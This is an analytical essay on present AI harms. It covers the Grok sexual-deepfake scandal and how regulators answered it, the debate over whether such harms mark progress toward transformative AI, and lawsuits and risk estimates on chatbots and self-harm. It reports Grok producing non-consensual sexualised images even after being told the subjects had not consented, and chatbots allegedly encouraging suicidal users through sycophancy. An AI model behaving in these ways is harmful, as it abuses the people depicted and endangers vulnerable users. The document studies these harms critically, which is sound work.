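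They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period of 11 days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million images, but its definition also covered men, children and people in swimwear.

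The group extrapolated its figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That wording is too strong, because the true number could be lower and the group did not use a legal definition of a sexualised image.

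Nobody knows how many people these images depicted, since one person can appear in many of them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also notes that the group didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate edited photos of real people from images that Grok had invented. According to The Guardian, a doctoral researcher in Dublin found that nearly three quarters of about 500 posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That suggests a large share of the images had real victims, though 500 posts is a small sample of the total.

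Most of the victims were probably not famous. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, in which software identified a public figure in only 6% of Grok's images.

On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither change initially covered Grok's separate app and website. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit content was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images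 when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

The number of images Grok generated rose 14-fold in nine days following a post by its owner, then fell sharply after a decision about who could use the feature. Neither change reflected a change in AI capability. Nudify tools already existed, and Grok added a huge audience, free access and public replies that the victim would often see. Like the Bing episode, the scandal was evidence of a careless release rather than of how far AI had advanced.

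### What governments did

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but that duty took effect only in May 2026, months after the Grok scandal. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that the vast majority targeted individuals who make, request or share the images, while only five explicitly covered technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bans operators of websites and apps from letting users nudify photos.

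In 2025, the UK Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, and the law took effect in early 2026. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties in question, including assessing the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to a service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

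By October, Ofcom had gathered most of its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of images on Grok's separate app and website, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, but the company agreed to restrict them after Ofcom contacted it. In September, Ofcom (2026) had also warned other technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

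The European Union has gone furthest. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban may not cover everything Grok did. Its text, in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, refers to a person's "intimate parts" and to sexually explicit activities, so a picture of someone in a bikini might fall outside it. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January.

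The Commission also has an open case against X under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. She doubts that new bans are the best response when regulators haven't fully enforced existing rules.

None of these measures depended on a view about transformative AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, justified the EU's ban by calling non-consensual deepfake nudes a form of gender-based violence, a reason that would be just as good if AI never improved again.

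### Which harms come first

The critics below wrote mostly about existential risk and superintelligence, but their objections also apply to the milestone claim, some better than others.

Treating harms as milestones draws the most attention to those that involve new abilities. By that standard, a fake nude that a teenager's classmate makes of her with a three-year-old app matters least, even if she has to change schools. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes a related complaint. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that putting numbers on far-off catastrophes pushes aside harms that are harder to quantify, such as violations of dignity.

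Loi and colleagues criticize longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives. Its expected value is ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today, so on this view it outweighs any present harm. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is a guess, and that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

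The milestone claim doesn't require longtermism, however. It concerns only how strongly each harm indicates progress toward transformative AI, so a harm that is weak evidence of progress can still be the one police should deal with first. The objection becomes serious when people use a ranking of this kind to set priorities, for example when an official decides which AI harms to fund work on based on how novel they are.

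The critics' concern for dignity also suggests a more personal objection, that citing a victim's experience as a sign of coming superintelligence uses her to argue about something else. Using people's suffering as evidence isn't wrong in itself. Cancer registries do it with every patient, and few people mind because the purpose is to prevent or treat more cancers. The woman in a Grok image gets no such benefit from a debate about when AI will automate research. She might reasonably object to being used as an example, particularly as her case adds almost nothing to the evidence and people can discuss AI timelines using benchmark results, which don't involve victims.

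### Momentum and publicity

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender think talk of AI catastrophe overstates what weak systems can do. In their Scientific American essay, they compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and say chatbots have no understanding and cannot reason. On their view, a deepfake is a harm done with a tool that companies have oversold, so treating it as a step towards a superhuman machine would be absurd.

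The essay's picture of what AI can do is out of date, whether or not AI systems understand anything. Systems that take over a hardened network in 15 hours, or do hours of skilled programming, are not giving random answers. But sexual deepfakes were never the evidence for those abilities, so Hanna and Bender can be wrong about AI in general and still be right that this harm is not evidence of progress toward transformative AI.

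Loi and colleagues worry that people who treat superintelligence as destiny turn it into a fixed constraint on policy, when it should be one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. The word "milestone" does encourage this, because it implies a destination already chosen. The Grok images are a reminder that companies and regulators make decisions along the way. But a forecast needn't assume that anything is inevitable. Someone can think transformative AI is likely within a few years because they expect companies to keep building it and governments to let them.

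The critics also suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk. Hanna and Bender say the companies use it to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Loi and colleagues add that the risk is convenient for business, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and don't matter if it wipes everyone out. Meanwhile, a company can advertise its safety research and avoid responsibility for harms it is causing now.

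*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this reasoning premise by premise and finds gaps. Investment in AI grew at the same time as talk of extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Companies have also publicly expressed a lot of concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

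An argument can be useful to a company and still be true, so this objection is a reason to check the evidence more carefully when companies supply it. Present harms can also bring a company attention. On January 6, during the Grok scandal, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history without mentioning the images.

### Does it distract people?

The most common objection is that attention is limited, so work on hypothetical catastrophes takes time away from helping people whom AI is hurting today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a moderate version of this argument. It accepts that highly capable AI could be extremely dangerous, but recommends that policymakers and researchers devote most of their limited resources to more urgent problems.

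Part of the case for that order was that such AI seemed remote. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a normal human technician. Fifteen months later, METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. The recommendation can no longer rest on there being plenty of time, but it could still be right, because we know much more about how to help the victims of deepfakes than about how to control a superintelligent system.

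Researchers can test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments in PNAS, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how worried participants were about various risks.

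Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. If the distraction objection were right about individuals, their concern about present harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about existential ones. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

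The result applies only to what people say shortly after reading a few headlines. Survey respondents can say they are worried about two things without giving anything up, but a foundation can't spend the same money twice and a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

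Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on making AI systems do what people intend. This would show distraction from present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on those harms. Open Philanthropy might have spent it on malaria or animal welfare instead.

Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have distracted lawmakers much in 2026 either. Extinction risk was in the news more than ever, yet the EU and Minnesota both banned nudify tools. Perhaps they would have acted sooner if people had talked less about extinction. A better test would compare similar legislatures or funders that gave different amounts of time to catastrophic risk, and see whether those that gave it more did less about deepfakes.

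Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the milestone claim. That claim starts from present harms, so it might draw more attention to them than a headline about extinction does. But it could be the wrong kind of attention if readers come away wondering what AI will do next rather than how to get an image taken down.

### Near-term and long-term

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that splitting the field into near-term and long-term camps is a mistake because the problems are connected. Work on making today's systems reliable may help with later ones, and the institutions governments build now will influence how they handle more advanced AI. Brookings partly agrees, because it thinks research on today's misbehaving models might provide clues about more dangerous ones.

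Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone looked at the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They found that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

- Is the concern about existing AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Is it about immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Is the harm well understood or speculative?
- Does the person care about harms of every size, or mainly about extreme ones?

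A harm can be "near-term" in one sense and "long-term" in another. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl comes from an existing system and the harm is well understood, but copies of the image could harm her for decades. An AI that rapidly improves itself is a speculative and extreme concern, yet some forecasters expect it soon, in 2027. The labels also make the milestone claim sound more natural than it is, because they make the two harms seem like points on the same timeline, and it is then easy to assume that the first leads to the second.

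People with either concern can often support the same rules. One example is Ofcom's requirement to assess risks before significant changes. Such an assessment should have caught Grok's image editing before millions of people used it, and the same requirement could catch an agent that can break into company networks. Access for outside researchers would also help with both concerns. In Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*, AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into non-consensual sexual images on the platform. Staffing matters too. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and a company that short of safety staff is unlikely to handle a more dangerous system well.

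The overlap has limits. A duty to remove images within 48 hours does nothing about an agent that gets out of its test environment, and a cap on the computing power used for training would still let people use the copies of Stable Diffusion already on their computers.

Loi and colleagues suggest another connection, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. Sexual deepfakes could plausibly contribute to this. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of whom were women. If such abuse drives women out of politics, it damages the institutions that would have to deal with advanced AI. This argument resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis rather than the milestone claim.

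Two harms can share a remedy without one being evidence of the other. A sprinkler system works against both kitchen fires and arson, but a kitchen fire isn't evidence that an arsonist is coming. Whether the same risk assessment would help with both harms doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. Supporters of a rule requiring that assessment therefore don't need to agree about transformative AI, and they gain nothing by presenting deepfake victims as proof that it is coming.

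## Chatbots and self-harm: measuring a harm on its own terms

Anyone who stops treating AI harms as milestones toward transformative AI still needs a way to tell which harms are getting worse and decide what to do about them. Self-harm after chatbot conversations is a hard test case because the data are poor and it is rarely clear what the chatbot contributed.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others on undisclosed terms. Her case formally ended in October 2026,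 according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records. Character.AI declared bankruptcy the same week. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so we can't conclude that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

OpenAI has faced similar claims since August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies causing his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to the company, Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account.

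By December 2026 a single judge in San Francisco was handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida had also sued the company in June, and eight more states followed in October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

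Moen found that, as of late October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The families' claims about the chatbots' role therefore remain allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish what happened. Causation can also differ between two deaths in the same family. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a case in which a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The judge let separate lawsuits over the two deaths continue, partly because ChatGPT might have caused one death and not the other.

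### Asking a question that data can answer

"Are chatbots driving people to suicide?" is too vague to measure. Mengesha and colleagues make an analyst settle four things before counting anything. Their choices for this harm were:

- **Who or what is at risk:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **What exposes them to the harm:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
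- **Which event to count:** the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- **Over what time:** a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

These studies count bad responses, and many people who get one will come to no harm. Counting responses makes the question answerable, but we can't use the answer to work out how many people died because of a chatbot.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately. An authoritative source is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are missing too, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abstain. Otherwise the two trends place the harm on one of four trajectories:

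| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what works |

A harm is unclassifiable if either trend is too flat or too uncertain to call.

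Incident databases were little help with this question. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of which covered an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 2025 entries were about individual people.

### The calculation

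Mengesha and colleagues began by estimating the number of weekly chatbot users in the US. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the US. Adding other chatbots, based on their share of web traffic, brings the US total to about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For 34 million users, that is 51,000 conversations a week. Applied over full years, the rate gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

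Finally, they needed the share of these conversations that went wrong. From OpenAI's test results they took 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. The paper gives only yearly totals, but assuming that the number of users grew steadily through 2025 reproduces them closely:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with an undesired response | Undesired responses |
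|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

Undesired responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.67, while relevant conversations tripled:

*harm per conversation in 2025, relative to 2024 = 1.67 / 3 = 0.56*

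The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Total harm rose by two thirds, but harm per conversation fell by 44%, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, as they did for self-driving cars.

All of the improvement came after July 2025, which the yearly comparison obscures. The first seven months of 2025 had more undesired responses than all of 2024, at the same rate per conversation. In the last three months of the year, undesired responses occurred at an annual rate of about 1.4 million, well below the 2024 total. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and a reversal within one period.

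Much of the later improvement came from work on this particular problem. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on the October update, and the failure rate in its tests fell by more than half within one model generation. A company's choices can evidently change this harm a great deal in two months, which is another reason not to measure how advanced AI is by this harm.

### How the result could change

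Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with those margins gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The margins are rough guesses, so the decimal places mean little. Mitigating is the best single answer, but its lead is too small to be confident in it.

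The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although each harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of users affects both figures and cancels out when calculating harm per conversation. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rates, which are the least certain numbers in the calculation.

OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The error rates also depend on the test. On a separate test of self-harm intent in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August model fell short about 13% of the time and the October model about 7%.

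The trend is more reliable than the totals. If true failure rates were a tenth of the test rates throughout, there would have been 240,000 undesired responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the ratio would still be 0.56. Real traffic also supports the last step, the fall from 20% to 8%. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% after the update, close to the 60% reduction in the test rates.

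The earlier step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is less certain. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be a reduction of 87%. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so their figure isn't a firm one either. Other chatbots may also have improved less than ChatGPT. The same monthly reconstruction shows how much these doubts matter:

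| Assumption about August to December 2025 | Undesired responses in 2025 | Harm per conversation relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.0 million | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT improved by only 52% | 5.2 million | 0.71 |
| Other chatbots, with 40% of users, did not improve | 5.4 million | 0.73 |
| Both of these | 6.1 million | 0.83 |

Harm per conversation falls in every version, but in the last one it falls by only about a sixth.

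An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the prominent deaths involve teenagers, and Character.AI, which is popular with them, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. Its characters tend to agree with users. The trajectory for teenagers on such apps could be escalating even if the overall trajectory is mitigating, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing them separately.

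Nearly all of this depends on one company's account of its own product, and the company faces dozens of lawsuits over that product. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Requiring chatbot companies to report such figures every year, measured the same way each time, would probably improve the estimate more than any refinement of the method.

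### What would have happened without the chatbot

A falling failure rate doesn't show whether people in distress are better or worse off for having chatbots. That is a question about marginal risk, or how much harm chatbots add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a procedure for assessing it. They designed it for deliberate misuse of models that anyone can download, and found that most earlier studies of such misuse had not clearly established the marginal risk. Its six steps, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists them, can be adapted to self-harm:

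1. **Specify the threat.** Someone with suicidal thoughts confides in a chatbot for weeks, and its agreeable responses deepen those thoughts or put the person off seeking help. A companion app that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it would need its own analysis.
2. **Estimate the risk that already exists.** People killed themselves long before chatbots, and some found encouragement on internet forums. If OpenAI's account of Adam Raine is accurate, he was at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, though ChatGPT could still have made things worse.
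3. **Examine the existing defences.** These include relatives, doctors and crisis lines such as 988 in the United States. They depend on somebody noticing or on the person reaching out, and a private conversation with a chatbot may make both less likely.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** This means comparing similar people with and without the chatbot. The calculation above contains no such comparison.
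5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** OpenAI can update ChatGPT for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a model that people have downloaded. But long conversations are difficult. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company describes working to keep its safeguards reliable in them.
6. **State the uncertainty and assumptions.** Here the main ones are the failure rates and the lack of a comparison group.

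The fourth step has to include distress that chatbots relieve. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. In another survey, 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Some of these people may have nobody else to talk to late at night. But the surveys don't measure whether using chatbots helps them.

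Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people in distress talk to a chatbot, which causes 10 suicide attempts and prevents 30. That is a net reduction of 20 attempts, but only the 10 it caused will appear in lawsuits and news stories. If it instead caused 30 and prevented 10, the lawsuits would still reveal only some of the harm. So neither court cases nor the number of users can settle whether chatbots prevent more suicide attempts than they cause.

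Even a large net benefit wouldn't excuse a fault that the company could fix. A design change that would protect the 10 without losing the 30 is worth making.

The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers use inconsistent baselines for marginal risk, including human performance and competitors' models. A chatbot might be safer than last year's version, worse than a trained counsellor and better than no help at all. A company that compares its chatbot only with last year's version can report falling risk every year without finding out whether the chatbot is safe enough.

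### Remedies that don't need a forecast

The calculation suggests that changes to the model can work quickly. Many of the lawsuits focus on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is especially dangerous when a user describes a delusion or a wish to die. Regulators could require companies to test for sycophancy before release, including in long conversations, and to consult clinicians, as OpenAI did.

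Age limits would protect some of the most vulnerable users. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and Thubron reports that OpenAI barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors. But such rules work only if the company knows how old its users are. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT was still discussing suicide with his son that spring. Age limits also don't cover adults, who were many of the dead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families had brought wrongful death claims.

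Referring people to a crisis line takes little effort and is hard to object to, but some families want more. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, lawsuits filed in November 2025 demanded that chatbots end conversations about self-harm and immediately alert an emergency contact. Ending the conversation could abandon someone who has just asked for help. Automatic alerts could often be false because suicidal conversations are rare. Among 100,000 weekly users, about 150 show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time. It would flag nearly all of those 150 people, but also about 1,000 who show no such signs, so about seven in eight alerts would be false.

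That may be acceptable if an alert only displays a phone number, but much less so if the alert calls someone's mother or the police. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that can contact another person when a user reports suicidal intentions, but that some such features are only for adults who have agreed in advance. Requiring consent avoids many unwanted calls, though people at risk may be among the least likely to sign up.

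Liability would give companies a financial reason to do all of this without a regulator specifying each measure. Their liability depends largely on whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since makers of defective products can be liable even if they took reasonable care. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case ruled that Character.AI's app was a product for the purposes of her claims about defects in the app, rather than ideas expressed in it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The San Francisco cases may decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

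Someone who thinks transformative AI is a century away has the same reasons to support these remedies as someone who expects it next year. One demand in the state lawsuits is different. It would restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). This could be a good idea, but the self-harm cases are no evidence for it, because a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager a terrible answer without being able to improve itself. Iowa's complaint separates the issues more clearly by putting OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents in its own count.

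### What this approach can't see

Measuring harms one at a time is retrospective. Mengesha and colleagues published their 2025 figures in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. They acknowledge that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Someone has to think of the right question first, and in 2021 few people were asking how chatbots would answer millions of suicidal users.

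A sudden rise in capability, like the one on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, would be a bigger problem. A yearly comparison of real attacks would show the rise only after criminals had used the new ability, and hospitals might have had no time to prepare.

Marginal risk has a related weakness. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened before. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Past suicides can help us judge how much chatbots add to the risk of suicide, but loss of control has no comparable record because it has never happened.

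Defenders of the milestone claim could rightly say that a society that deals only with measured harms will always be late, but reading more into those harms wouldn't help. The self-harm figures for 2025 gave no indication that AI agents would be able to take over a hardened network in 2026, whereas the institute's tests showed it directly. Forecasting and testing should therefore be a separate job, with its own staff and budget, so that preparing for new dangers doesn't have to wait until enough people get hurt.

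*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that this work needs scenarios to fit its estimates into a coherent picture, and estimates to justify a threshold for action. A government might, for example, describe how AI agents could shut down several hospitals at once, estimate how likely that is, and decide in advance which test result would trigger emergency measures. It could do all of this without taking a view on whether chatbots are getting better or worse at talking to suicidal people.

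Monitoring and forecasting can still inform each other. After studying how people used ChatGPT, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models. Monitoring can supply such tests for known harms. Forecasters also have to propose tests for harms that haven't happened yet, and some of those tests will prove unnecessary.
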